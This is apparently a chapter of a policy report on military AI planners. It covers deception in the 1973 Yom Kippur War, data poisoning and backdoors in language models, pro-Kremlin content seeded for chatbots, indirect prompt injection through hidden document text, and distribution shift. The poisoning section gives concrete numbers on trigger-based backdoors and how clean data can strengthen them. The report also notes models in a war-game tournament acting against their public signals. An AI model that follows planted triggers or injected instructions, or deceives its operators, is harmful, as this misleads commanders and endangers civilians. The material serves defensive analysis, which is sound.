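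Geist expects deception to become so effective that states will seek security mainly by making it harder for rivals to see what is happening. Another review of the book, Insight Turkey's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, calls the proposed method "engineered multistability," which means creating situations with several reasonable interpretations that nobody can immediately confirm or rule out. It praises the idea but criticizes the book for offering no specific policies on crisis management or arms control.

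Experts disagree about whether better deception would make the world safer. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Geist with Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who think the prospect of a rival developing superintelligent AI could create opportunities for a disarming strike. If Geist is right, better deception would make such strikes less likely to succeed and so help nuclear deterrence survive. But Geist and Blumenthal also expect governments to feel less secure, because even if a rival sincerely opened its bases to inspection, they could still suspect it of staging what the inspectors saw. In August 2026, a US special operations leader warned that AI-enabled deception raises the chances of a large conflict (Tucker 2026, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*).

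### Advantages a machine may have

An AI planner could still be harder to deceive than a human staff because it can compare far more reports than people can read. It can immediately check a report of voices behind friendly lines against thermal images, radio signals and footprints in drone photographs. Each check gives the deceiver another detail to fake, and missing one could expose the deception.

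An AI planner also has no career to protect. Heuer describes analysts who compare each day's reports with the previous day's and rarely go back over all the evidence. An AI planner could reassess all the reports every hour, without seeing its earlier conclusions, and estimate how likely those reports would be if the apparent attack were a feint. But designers would have to build it this way. If it receives its earlier assessments along with the new reports, it may anchor on them much as a person would.

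Heuer also recommends a separate staff to look for deception, because being more alert to it often isn't enough. Another AI system could do that job continuously. It would need to avoid being too quick to suspect deception, since rejecting true evidence can be as harmful as accepting false evidence. Early in the Second World War, a German aircraft carrying secret plans for attacking the Low Countries made a forced landing in Belgium. The Belgians obtained the plans but took them for a deception, because they didn't believe the Germans could be so careless.

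AI can also plan deceptions, and the models in Payne's tournament often acted against their public signals. A planner with data on its own forces' locations, sensor signatures and normal behavior could test thousands of false stories in simulation before recommending one. Geist and Blumenthal point out that the side that is hiding has good data about its own forces, while the side searching for them has to work with incomplete and possibly false data. The same AI system is therefore likely to be better at deceiving an enemy than at detecting an enemy's deceptions.

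## Israel's fixed assumption before the 1973 war

People can apply a rule as rigidly as any machine, and an enemy can exploit that. On October 6, 1973, Egypt and Syria took Israel by surprise, although Israeli intelligence had watched both armies gather at the front and had received repeated warnings. Its analysts explained the warnings away because they firmly believed Egypt would not go to war without certain capabilities, which it still lacked when it attacked.

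### The Concept

Israelis came to call this view the Concept. The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry into the failure, describes it as two beliefs:

- Egypt would not start a war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel, and especially to paralyze the Israeli air force by hitting its main airfields.
- Syria would launch an all-out attack only at the same time as Egypt.

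Together, these beliefs led Israel to judge the risk of attack from either neighbor by Egypt's equipment. As long as Egypt couldn't strike Israel's airfields, Israel assumed both fronts were safe.

The assumption was sensible at first. In June 1967, Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground within hours, then routed the Egyptian army and captured the Sinai Peninsula. Egypt's leaders wanted Sinai back, but the usual Israeli reasoning, as Shalom (2024) describes it, was that these leaders knew Egypt was weaker and feared another crushing defeat. Israel also had inside information. Bregman's *Israel's Wars, 1947-1993* traces the Concept to documents from Ashraf Marwan, a close aide of Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat. Marwan was an agent of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service.

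The Concept also had a good record. Sadat called 1971 the decisive year, but it passed without a war. In November 1972, Mossad sources reported that he had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December. Israel State Archives' *December 1972* summarizes the meetings that followed. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, said the chance that Egypt would try to cross the Suez Canal, then the front line, was "close to zero." Several ministers warned against relying too much on logic, and Prime Minister Golda Meir said of a war, "It isn't logical, it shouldn't happen, but it might." Within weeks, Israel heard that Sadat had backed down for the moment, so Zeira again appeared to be right.

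### A different kind of war

By then, Sadat had given up on the war the Concept described. According to The Algemeiner's *The Yom Kippur War* (2020), he had realized that Egypt couldn't retake Sinai in an all-out offensive and had chosen a limited goal his army could reach. A Mossad telegram from the night before the attack, translated in Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior*, gives Marwan's account of the plan. Egypt's army would cross the canal under the protection of anti-aircraft missiles, advance about 10 kilometers, stop short of the Sinai mountain passes and try to hold that ground.

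An army that stays within range of its own anti-aircraft missiles only has to keep enemy aircraft away from a narrow strip of land, not paralyze the enemy's air force. According to the telegram, Egypt's new medium-range missiles also weren't ready and wouldn't be used in the attack. Israeli intelligence had been watching for weapons of that kind, and its view that Egypt couldn't yet use them was still correct on the eve of the war, but the attack no longer depended on them.

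The belief that Syria would not attack without Egypt held true, since the two attacked together. But it also gave analysts who had ruled out an Egyptian attack a reason to dismiss warnings from the Syrian front.

### How Egypt disguised its preparations

In *Strategic deception in the October War*, the fullest Egyptian account cited here, Mansour (2023) praises the deception as a work of genius and may overstate what it achieved. Mansour dates the planning to May 1971, when Sadat put Ahmed Ismail in charge of Egypt's intelligence service and told him to prepare a deception plan. An Egyptian field marshal, cited by mideast.co.il, recalled that in August 1971 Sadat warned his generals against "routine military thinking" because the enemy expected it.

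In July 1972, Sadat sent home about 20,000 Soviet military experts. Mansour counts this as part of the deception, but also says that Egypt began carrying out the plan only on October 26, three months later, when Ismail became minister of war. So the quarrel with Moscow may have been genuine and turned out to be useful. In December, Zeira drew the conclusion Egypt would have wanted, saying that the experts' departure had shaken the Egyptians' confidence in their own strength. Israeli spies also reported large Egyptian orders for weapons and spare parts. According to The Week's *Sadat cried wolf-wolf; Israel turned a deaf ear* (2026), this made Israeli leaders doubt that Egypt was equipped for war.

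In April 1973, Sadat told *Newsweek* that he intended to launch a military operation soon, as Ahram Online's *Fifty years on* (2023) recounts. Israel received new warnings of an Egyptian attack from April 11. The army prepared for war, although Zeira still thought it unlikely. When no attack came, his estimate seemed to be confirmed again. But the absence of an attack was weak evidence of whether Sadat had been bluffing or had postponed a real one.

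Egypt held repeated exercises near the canal from May to August. According to The Week's popular account, Israel prepared for battle each time. RIEAS argues that these false alarms conditioned Israel to ignore the real preparations, and that analysts should have asked whether the activity was routine or something new disguised as routine.

In the last weeks before the war, Egypt added many smaller signs of peace. Sadat discussed an oil pipeline that an American company would build from Suez to the Mediterranean. On September 27, Egypt told its diplomats to take a peaceful tone about Sinai. Ministers traveled abroad, and the government announced that Britain's Princess Margaret would visit Cairo on October 7. According to an anonymous website, yom-kippur-1973.info, Egyptian media reported the demobilization of 20,000 reservists on October 4, and soldiers fished and ate oranges by the canal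 on the morning of the attack. These details are less certain than the diplomatic ones.

Egypt also hid the date from its own army. The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93 percent of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur* reports that only 18 of 281 captured Egyptian officers had known two days before the attack that it was coming. Most of the others thought they were on an exercise and could behave accordingly.

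### The warnings

Israel still received several warnings. In September, King Hussein of Jordan secretly met Meir and told her that Egypt and Syria were planning to attack. Brookings' *Enigma* notes that Hussein had just come from a summit in Cairo with Sadat and Syria's president, Hafez al-Assad. On October 1 and 3, Benjamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in Southern Command, gave his superior documents pointing to Egyptian war preparations, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*. The documents never reached the head of military intelligence. Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* reports that another intelligence officer was reprimanded for predicting a Syrian attack.

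Meir also had doubts. When she asked what was making the Arab armies so nervous, intelligence officers replied that their alert "stems from their fear of us," according to The Algemeiner's *Golda Meir* (2020). On October 5 her government asked the US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, to assure Egypt, Syria and the Soviet Union that Israel wasn't about to attack. Tsoref notes in *Golda Meir’s Leadership in the Yom Kippur War* that the message also threatened a forceful response if they attacked first. Egypt wasn't frightened, so the reassurance could not calm it.

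By then the Soviet Union was flying its advisers' families out, and Soviet ships had left Alexandria. According to Ynetnews, Zeira offered three possible explanations: the Soviets feared an Israeli attack, they feared an Egyptian and Syrian attack, or they had fallen out with their allies. The second was correct, but Zeira said that none of this changed the basic assessment and rated the likelihood of war "low and even lower than low."

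Zeira also expected to find out if the assumption was wrong. In talks quoted in The Australian Jewish News' *'Wrong assessments'*, he said that if the Arabs were about to attack, "we will get better indications." Israel had secret listening devices inside Egypt to provide such warning, but intelligence officers switched them on for only a few hours in the days before the war. The political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph accuses Zeira of misleading political leaders by not telling them the devices were mostly off, according to INSS's *Sudden Attack*, a review of Bar-Joseph's book. Zeira denied misusing the devices. Whoever is right, leaders who thought the devices were running could take the lack of warnings from them as evidence that no attack was coming.

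Nearly 24 hours before the attack, Zeira received an urgent warning that it was coming. The Times of Israel's *Also released, scathing exchange general had with war probe* says that he kept it from the government for more than 10 hours. Meir's military secretary woke her at 3:50 the next morning with Marwan's warning, which the head of the Mossad had gone to London to collect. According to Israel State Archives' *The Yom Kippur War, October 1973*, the estimate went from "low probability" to near certainty, and Israel began calling up its reserves. Intelligence now expected the attack at 6 p.m., but it began at about 2 p.m., before most of the reserves could reach the front. Israel eventually pushed both armies back but lost more than 2,600 people.

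### Acting on a low probability

The Agranat Commission criticized the estimate. It also found that the chief of staff, David Elazar, should have recommended calling up some reserves at the start of that week and many more by October 5, even if Egypt's intentions were still unclear.

Even a low estimate of the chance of war could justify calling up the reserves. Suppose an analyst has seen 20 Egyptian exercises pass without a war. Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary case of each outcome, which gives a 1 in 22 chance, or about 4.5%, that the next exercise leads to war. If being caught unprepared is 50 times as bad as a needless call-up, calling up the reserves is worthwhile whenever the chance of war is above about 2%. An analyst who knew only Egypt's record of false alarms would therefore have recommended a call-up.

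Nobody could compare "lower than low" with a threshold like this, because it isn't a number. Elazar admitted on October 5 that Israel lacked sufficient proof that the Arabs didn't intend to attack. But military intelligence had promised to give enough warning for an orderly call-up of reserves, and the army trusted that promise so completely that it had no detailed plan for holding both fronts with its regular forces alone. The army deferred to its intelligence staff almost as fully as the militaries in this report would defer to an AI planner.

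### Deception or self-deception

Historians disagree about how much of the surprise was due to Egyptian deception, and the commission's findings support both sides. The commission blamed military intelligence for "obdurate adherence" to the Concept, but also concluded that Egypt had misled Israel by pretending to hold an exercise.

Shlaim (1976), in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, drew heavily on the commission's report and asked why Israel misread Arab intentions despite ample, accurate information about Arab troop movements. Shlaim looked for the answer in psychology and in how intelligence organizations work. INSS (2025) similarly groups 1973 with the German invasion of the Soviet Union and the Chinese attack in Korea as cases in which analysts misinterpreted reliable warnings.

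According to *Israel’s Foreign Policy and its Intelligence Failure in 1973*, Bar-Joseph goes further, arguing that Egyptian secrecy and deception mattered little and that the failure came from a few key analysts' strong need to settle on an answer and stop looking. A reviewer of his later book, in INSS's *Sudden attack* (2022), objects that blaming one or two people oversimplifies what happened. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel’s Surprise in the 1973 War* argues that documents from the time show the commission was wrong to blame an intelligence Concept at all.

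Bregman gives Egypt the most credit, claiming that Marwan had become a double agent and that Sadat sent him to London to mislead Israel about the hour of the attack. Officers who held important intelligence posts during the war have defended Marwan as a genuine source, and the telegram supports their view. It disclosed the date, both fronts and the depth of the Egyptian advance, and included Marwan's suggestion that Israel might prevent the war by publishing what it knew. If Bregman is right, Egypt risked the entire operation to gain four hours.

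According to the same telegram, the Egyptians were surprised by how little Israel was doing. They thought that either Israel was confident and ready to destroy their army, or it didn't understand what was happening. If that is accurate, Egypt had prepared its cover story without being sure that the Israelis would believe it, and was not relying on precise knowledge of the Concept.

The cover story and the Concept probably worked together. Suppose analysts think there is a 1% chance of war, then receive four independent reports, each five times as likely before a war as during an exercise. The odds of war rise from 1:99 to 625:99, a probability of about 86%. If the analysts assume that a big exercise would produce the same reports just as often, their estimate stays at 1% no matter how many reports arrive. Egypt's exercise offered a harmless explanation for the reports, and the Concept gave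 Israeli analysts a reason to keep accepting it, even for a deployment that the commission called unprecedented in size.

### If the analyst had been an AI planner

Egypt could test Israel's reactions only by holding real exercises and watching what Israel did. An enemy with a surrogate model of an AI planner could check in advance how large a build-up the planner would still dismiss as an exercise.

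The case also gives little reason to expect human judgment to catch a planner's mistake. Meir was skeptical from the start, but only one organization was producing intelligence assessments, so she had no rival estimate to consult. The commission decided that the defense minister, Moshe Dayan, had not been obliged to order more precautions than his military advisers recommended. Elazar, who lost his post over the same decisions, complained in his resignation letter that the commission had judged the two of them by different standards, according to Israel State Archives' *Golda Meir’s Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974*. A future inquiry might similarly excuse a commander for approving whatever the planner proposed.

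An AI planner has no reputation to protect, so it might have changed its estimate sooner, but only if its analysis included the possibility of a limited war. A planner trained on Egypt's behavior up to 1971 could have learned the Concept too, which fit that record, and then faced a situation unlike its training data.

The greater danger may be that an AI planner would apply such a rule everywhere at once. In 1973, naval intelligence and some officers in the regional commands suspected that war was coming, partly because they had different information and jobs. Their superiors ignored most of them, but the Mossad had its own source and reported directly to the prime minister, and its warning gave Israel about ten hours to prepare. If every headquarters and agency had used the same planner, Israel might not have had that second opinion.

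Human organizations can also become uniform in their judgments. Shai writes in *Golda Meir* that intelligence assessments became established views once the chief of staff and the defense minister endorsed them. The CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013) acknowledges that the agency also concluded that the Arabs would not attack. The American estimate relied mainly on the Israeli one, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

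After the war, Israel gave other agencies a larger role in assessment and showed prime ministers more raw intelligence. The Cairo Review's *We Downplayed the Signs of Peace, Then Downplayed the Signs of War* (2023) considers these reforms useful overall but notes that the Palestinian uprising of 1987 was still a complete surprise. A military that relies on an AI planner could similarly add a second planner from a different developer, but this would help only to the extent that the two were trained on different data.

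Unlike Zeira, an AI planner can be tested extensively before a war. Its owners could give it thousands of invented crises in which an enemy without bombers masses its army at the border, and see whether its estimate of the risk of attack ever changes. If it never does, the planner has a fixed assumption like the Concept, but its owners will only discover this in advance if someone thinks to test for it.

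## Poisoning the data a planner learns from and reads

A planner can pick up a fixed assumption like the Concept by accident, from records that happen to point one way. An enemy could also try to plant one through data poisoning, which means putting false or crafted material into the data that an AI system learns from or consults. The most worrying form creates a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the system meets a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a name. Ordinary tests can easily miss the backdoor because they don't contain the trigger.

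Anyone can add to the public text that developers collect for a model's initial training, but years may pass before that text affects a planner. The military data used for fine-tuning, a later and smaller round of training, affects the planner more directly but is much harder to reach. A false article on a website could influence a plan the day it is published, if the planner reads it and treats it as true.

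### Text collected for initial training

Developers take most of a language model's initial training text from the public web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of one widely used training dataset.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker must control some fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on so much text. Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. These documents taught the models only to write gibberish after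 a trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise.

One hundred poisoned documents didn't work, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. At 0.1%, the share in one earlier study, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length. As training sets grow, an attacker has more places to put poisoned documents and little need to write more of them.

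The team also trained a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. The backdoor slowly weakened when training continued on clean text alone.

A backdoor that made a planner write gibberish would be useful sabotage at the start of a war, especially against a staff that no longer knows how to plan without the machine. But even a commander who approves everything would notice it. An enemy would gain more from a backdoor that made the planner underrate a threat whenever the trigger appeared in, say, intercepted radio traffic. The experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a model anything so complicated, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether complex behaviors need more poison. They also leave open whether even the gibberish backdoor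 would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. Their largest model was far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

Developers have the advantage of moving second, since the attacker has to commit to its documents before the developer inspects the data and the finished model. But 250 poisoned documents in the largest training set amount to roughly one in 620,000, if the other documents are of similar length. A filter would need fairly specific criteria to find them.

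### Military data used for fine-tuning

A military might fine-tune its planner on doctrine, exercise records, old plans and officers' ratings of draft plans. To poison that material, an enemy would need an insider, a compromised contractor or a way into the network. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate, although there is much less research on how practical this is than on how practical it is to poison the web.

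An enemy that did get in might again need only a small number of poisoned examples. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. The poisoned model did about as well on standard tests as an unpoisoned one, and it behaved normally when a prompt contained a phrase that merely resembled the trigger. A military could therefore run a planner poisoned this way through hundreds of exercises and see nothing wrong.

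In the worst case that Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe, a system passes its tests and then targets allied forces under certain conditions. They add that such behavior can persist despite standard safety measures, including tests by people trying to provoke it, according to existing research. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* gives a subtler example, in which surveillance software trained on contaminated terrain data misreads the tactical features of a battlefield.

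Poisoning that causes small errors might be harder to catch. Officers would investigate a strike on an ally, but if the planner misread a ridge line, they could assume it was an ordinary mistake. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, warns that as military AI becomes more complex, foreign interference becomes hard to distinguish from system failure.

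### How clean data can strengthen the poison

Testing each batch of data separately before adding it to the rest can miss poisoned data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. When the team fine-tuned the original model on these lists alone, it never answered in German. When they also included 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the fine-tuned model answered in German to 72% of questions that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't.

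The team found the same pattern in three other settings. In each, the clean data closely resembled the poisoned data but lacked the trigger.

| Poisoned data | Trigger | Behavior measured | Poison alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a German-speaking model | The name Michael | Answers in German | 0% | 72% |
| Bird names no longer in use | The name Michael | Answers like a person from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
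| Answers that cheat on simple tasks | An instruction to satisfy the grading script | Gives harmful or hostile answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Handwritten digits wrongly labeled 7 | A white patch in one corner | Reads other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Their explanation is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous on their own. Each contains both a number task and the name Michael, so training can't establish which of the two goes with German. The model mostly links German to the task, which is more prominent, so it doesn't use German on ordinary questions, which don't contain the task. The clean examples contain the same task without the name or any link to German, so adding them to training leaves the name as the only explanation.

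A simple statistical model expresses this as

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*꜀)),

where *L* is the fraction of the trait that the trained model shows when it meets the trigger, and *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The value *q* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* measure how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues set *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and nothing else, *L* is then about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples (*q* = 1) raises it to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones (*q* = 0) leaves it at 0.03.

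A contractor might supply exercise records that all carry the same heading, which the military then mixes with similar records from elsewhere. A model trained only on the contractor's batch might behave normally, while one trained on the mixture might have a backdoor triggered by the heading. To have a chance of finding the backdoor, the military would need to test the model trained on the whole mixture and include that heading in some test questions.

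Removing the heading before training might also help. When the team took the names out of all the number-list examples, the German answers disappeared in all nine versions they tried. They suggest standardizing such labels as a defense but haven't tested this. A planner would lose useful information, though, because the label on a report often indicates how far to trust it.

These results come from small models and from poison that the researchers made themselves, mostly with the same trigger name. The most dangerous behavior in the table increased the least. Clean data also doesn't always make a poison worse. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions reduced the German answers to zero. In an earlier study of a similar kind of transfer, taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased model nearly eliminated the transfer. A military therefore can't assume that adding clean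 data will dilute a poison, but it has no reason to think that clean data usually makes the poison worse.

### News, social media and other open sources

An enemy that can get false material into the sources a planner reads can mislead it without tampering with its training. This makes the record itself wrong, whereas a decoy leads an accurate sensor to a wrong conclusion. According to War on the Rocks, US military planners increasingly depend on social media and online news to understand civilian populations and track what adversaries are telling those populations, while AI agents fill the same channels with synthetic content. The Brennan Center lists social media and commercial data brokers among the sources that Maven searches.

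The best-known attempt to influence AI through open sources is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages. The sites have few human readers. In early 2025 the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, estimated that they publish more than 3 million articles a year and suggested that they might be meant mainly for the software that collects text for AI models.

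Measurements of the effect vary widely. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots and reported in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* that about 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, usually with a warning that the claim was disputed.

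The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. NewsGuard started from claims it knew the network was promoting, and some of its prompts asked the chatbot to write as though the claim were true. Alyukov and colleagues found that chatbots used Pravda sites mainly when reliable outlets had published little on the subject, and attributed this more to a shortage of good information than to successful manipulation. Newer models have since replaced the ones both studies tested.

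The smaller figure is reassuring for someone asking about the day's news, but less so for a military. A strategic planner would often need to know about subjects that reliable outlets rarely cover, such as the mood in a border district or the loyalties of a minor militia. A few dozen planted articles could make up most of the available material on such a subject. A planner with a low average rate of repeating false claims may therefore have a much higher rate on the questions an enemy cares about.

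Analysts have a decent chance of noticing this kind of poisoning because the material is public. They can check who runs a site, when it appeared and whether twenty outlets copied the same text. A planner could do some of these checks itself, but if it doesn't, it may treat the copies as independent sources.

An enemy might also settle for making open sources useless. Kunertova points out that flooding decision support systems with noisy data can worsen the fog of war for commanders if those systems lack quality controls. This takes less skill than planting a believable story, since the material doesn't have to be consistent.

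### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model receives both its operator's request and the documents it reads as text, and it has no completely reliable way to tell which parts are orders. An enemy can exploit this by writing a document that contains a command addressed to the AI, which researchers call indirect prompt injection. With a hidden command, the enemy tries to change the planner's actions directly instead of misleading it about the world with a false article.

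A harmless example comes from academic publishing. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* reported that 17 research papers, posted online by researchers from 14 institutions, contained hidden instructions telling any AI reviewer to give the paper a favorable review. The instructions were in white text or tiny type, so a human reader would see an ordinary page.

An enemy could similarly use an instruction in a captured file or a forum post to make a planner leave one road out of its comparison or trust a certain source. The possible damage depends on what the system is allowed to do. An AI that only writes summaries can produce a misleading summary, but an agent that can send messages or edit databases might pass on secrets or change records that other systems rely on. The enemy doesn't need access to the model, only a good guess about which documents it will read and how it will respond.

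Hidden instructions are easier to find afterwards than a backdoor, because the words remain in the document, where an investigator can search for them, while a backdoor is spread across billions of numbers that nobody can simply read. But someone has to suspect a problem first. An officer who sees only the planner's summary has no reason to, and one who opens the original document may not see the hidden text either. Developers train models to ignore such instructions, but the training doesn't always work.

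### Civilian data as a military target

Bresnick and Probasco attribute the appeal of corrupting data as a military strategy to the growth of AI analysis that depends on large amounts of data. They think the strategy could also profoundly affect civilian uses of data. They describe Russia, China and Israel, as well as the United States, as adopting sophisticated decision support systems for purposes ranging from logistics to cyber operations. As more militaries rely on such systems, more of them have something to gain by corrupting the data a rival's system reads.

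Much of the data a planner uses comes from civilian sources. *Closing the Front Door* (Licata, 2026) reports that US Central Command confirmed in April that it had received several threat reports about adversaries exploiting commercial location data to target or watch American personnel in the Persian Gulf. Those adversaries wanted the data to be accurate, but once enemies know that a military depends on such data, they have a reason to falsify it.

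Armies share maps, shipping records and location data with delivery firms, aid agencies and hospitals. If an enemy altered a public road database to misdirect a supply column, ambulances using the same database could go the wrong way too. A military might have satellite images to check the road against, but a hospital probably wouldn't, and might never learn that anyone had tampered with the data.

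Bad data can also get civilians killed more directly. According to Defense One (2024), the AI researchers Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker warned that using commercial AI models for military purposes would make innocent civilians more likely to become targets, and that adversaries could easily manipulate the tools.

Kunertova argues that military AI creates no vulnerabilities that differ in kind from existing cyber risks, but that depending on the system changes the consequences of an attack. That seems right for false reports and stolen passwords, although a backdoor that appears only after someone adds clean data has no obvious older equivalent. Her study also found that people remain the most vulnerable element because they fall for fraudulent emails and other manipulation. An enemy that wanted to corrupt a planner's fine-tuning data might well start by deceiving the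 person in charge of it.

### Why an enemy couldn't rely on poison

Keeping data classified only partly protects a planner. An outsider can't easily add false exercise records to a closed network, and reports from a military's own sensors are harder to alter than a web page. But decision support systems rely partly on commercial models, which learned from public text long before any military used them. A planner on a secret network can therefore still contain whatever its base model picked up from the web. Rosen and Anderson-Samways worry that developers and governments may not have tested these models enough for security.

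Provenance checks, which record where each piece of data came from and who has changed it since, have a similar gap. They can show that a report came unaltered from a particular drone or office, but not whether an honest official was repeating something false. Social media posts are often anonymous, so there may be almost nothing to check.

A bigger problem for the attacker is that it usually can't see whether the poison worked. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that a developer will collect and keep its documents, a 50% chance that the backdoor will survive later training, and a 50% chance that the rival military will build its planner on that model. The chance of all three is only 15%, far below the 75% that the attacker needed in the two-pass game when failure meant a large loss, so planning an invasion around the backdoor would be very risky.

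The enemy might plant a backdoor anyway, because 250 documents cost very little and it can decide later whether to use the backdoor. If the planner uses a commercial model, the enemy could also look for signs of the backdoor in the public version, although the military's version may differ and an update could remove the backdoor without either side knowing. False articles produce results sooner, but the enemy can't tell from troop movements alone whether the articles influenced the planner.

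Poison can also spread back to the country that released it. Text planted on the web to corrupt a rival's models will reach the attacker's own developers, who collect much of the same data. The attacker knows the trigger and could filter out its documents, but it would have to share the filter with its companies and perhaps its allies, any of whom might leak it. A backdoor could also return through distillation, if a company copied a rival's model that its own government had poisoned. Clarke and colleagues cite work in which one model passed a backdoor to another through training data that looked unrelated, though this depends on both models starting from the same base.

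The Lieber Institute expects countries that covertly corrupt rivals' AI to face the same treatment in return, though not necessarily by the same methods. An enemy could also do damage without a successful attack by leaking a claim that it had planted a backdoor, since no test can prove that a large model doesn't have one. A military that believed the claim might stop following a sound planner, while one that dismissed it couldn't be sure that the planner was safe.

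## Confronting a planner with situations it has not seen

A military can protect its planner's training data from poisoning and still lose because the enemy does something the data never included. Researchers call this distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use. A strategic planner learns from past wars, doctrine and simulations. The next war will probably differ from all three, because major wars are rare, doctrine describes how a military intends to fight, and a simulation contains only what its programmers thought to include.

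Good results in exercises can hide a planner's weakness in unfamiliar situations. If a planner produces a bad plan in 2% of familiar situations and 60% of unfamiliar ones, and one exercise in 1,000 is unfamiliar, it will produce a bad plan in about 2.06% of exercises. An enemy who can choose unfamiliar situations can raise the failure rate in war to 60%.

Training can make a planner worse at handling unfamiliar situations. In an example from Rosen and Anderson-Samways, developers reward a system for decisions consistent with existing doctrine. It may then do poorly against irregular tactics, which are hard to anticipate in training data. The models in WARBENCH also scored lower in irregular conflicts.

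A planner may also be highly confident in an unfamiliar situation. Suppose its only explanations for a troop build-up are an exercise and an invasion of the usual kind. The reports it receives would appear in 1 in 1,000 exercises and 1 in 100,000 such invasions. If it started from even odds, it now rates an exercise 100 times as likely as an invasion and is 99% confident that the build-up is an exercise. But that figure only compares the two explanations. Both fit the reports very poorly, and the truth may be a third that the planner doesn't have. To detect the problem, the planner would have to calculate how improbable the reports are under its best explanation, and it may do that only if its designers build in the check.

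### New weapons, new tactics and new aims

An enemy's secret weapon usually makes a few of the planner's facts wrong. If a missile's range is twice the figure the planner used, a port the planner marked as safe is in danger. The rest of the planner's reasoning may be sound, and the first strike on the port reveals the error.

New tactics can surprise a planner that has accurate data on the enemy's equipment. It may have a correct entry for each fishing boat, drone and truck the enemy owns, but no example of the enemy using them together. After the first attack, the planner has to work out what the enemy did and what else the same method could do, which is harder than correcting a recorded missile range.

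An enemy that adopts a new political aim changes what it counts as winning, as when Sadat gave up on retaking Sinai by force and settled for a strip of it. Sensors can't detect an aim, and the fighting may not reveal it for some time, because an army that wants 10 kilometers of desert and one that wants the whole peninsula both start by crossing the Suez Canal. A planner that measures progress in territory or destroyed targets could report steady success against an enemy that only has to hold out until voters on the planner's side lose patience.

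### How an enemy could create novelty on purpose

An enemy would start by finding out what the planner expects. The enemy could search a surrogate model of the planner for options that the planner would barely prepare for but that do well in simulation.

The enemy would then keep the chosen method out of the planner's data. Its troops would rehearse indoors or in small groups, and its public exercises would keep showing the old methods. When war came, it would use the new method on a large scale at once, because a small trial would give the planner an example to learn from.

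The longer the planner takes to adapt, the more the enemy gains. A planner built on a language model could adjust within minutes if somebody gave it an accurate report of the enemy's new method. If the model needed retraining, testing and approval, the adjustment could take weeks. A military that fully defers to the planner fights by the old assumptions until the planner adjusts.

Militaries already reserve some ways of operating radars, radios and other equipment for wartime, because these would help only if the enemy didn't know about them beforehand. US doctrine calls them wartime reserve modes. A radar might use one set of frequencies and pulse patterns in peacetime, when foreign aircraft and ships are listening, and another in combat. An AI system that had learned to identify the radar from peacetime recordings might then fail to recognize it.

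The Second World War shows how briefly the advantage can last. Britain discovered that strips of metal foil dropped from aircraft would fill German radar screens with false echoes, but held it back for more than a year, partly because Germany could copy it. Bomber Command first used the strips over Hamburg in July 1943 and lost 12 of 791 aircraft that night, about 1.5%. A month later it lost 56 of 727 over Berlin, about 7.7%. Berlin was a longer flight to a better-defended city, which explains some of the difference. But German controllers had also largely stopped using radar to guide fighters to single bombers, and were instead sending fighters in groups toward the bombers' route or target.

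### Millennium Challenge 2002

The most famous case of new tactics with familiar equipment comes from Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million exercise that ran for three weeks that summer and involved 13,500 US service members and 42 linked simulations. In a scenario set in 2007, the American side, Blue, faced Red, a fictional force on the Persian Gulf led by Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general.

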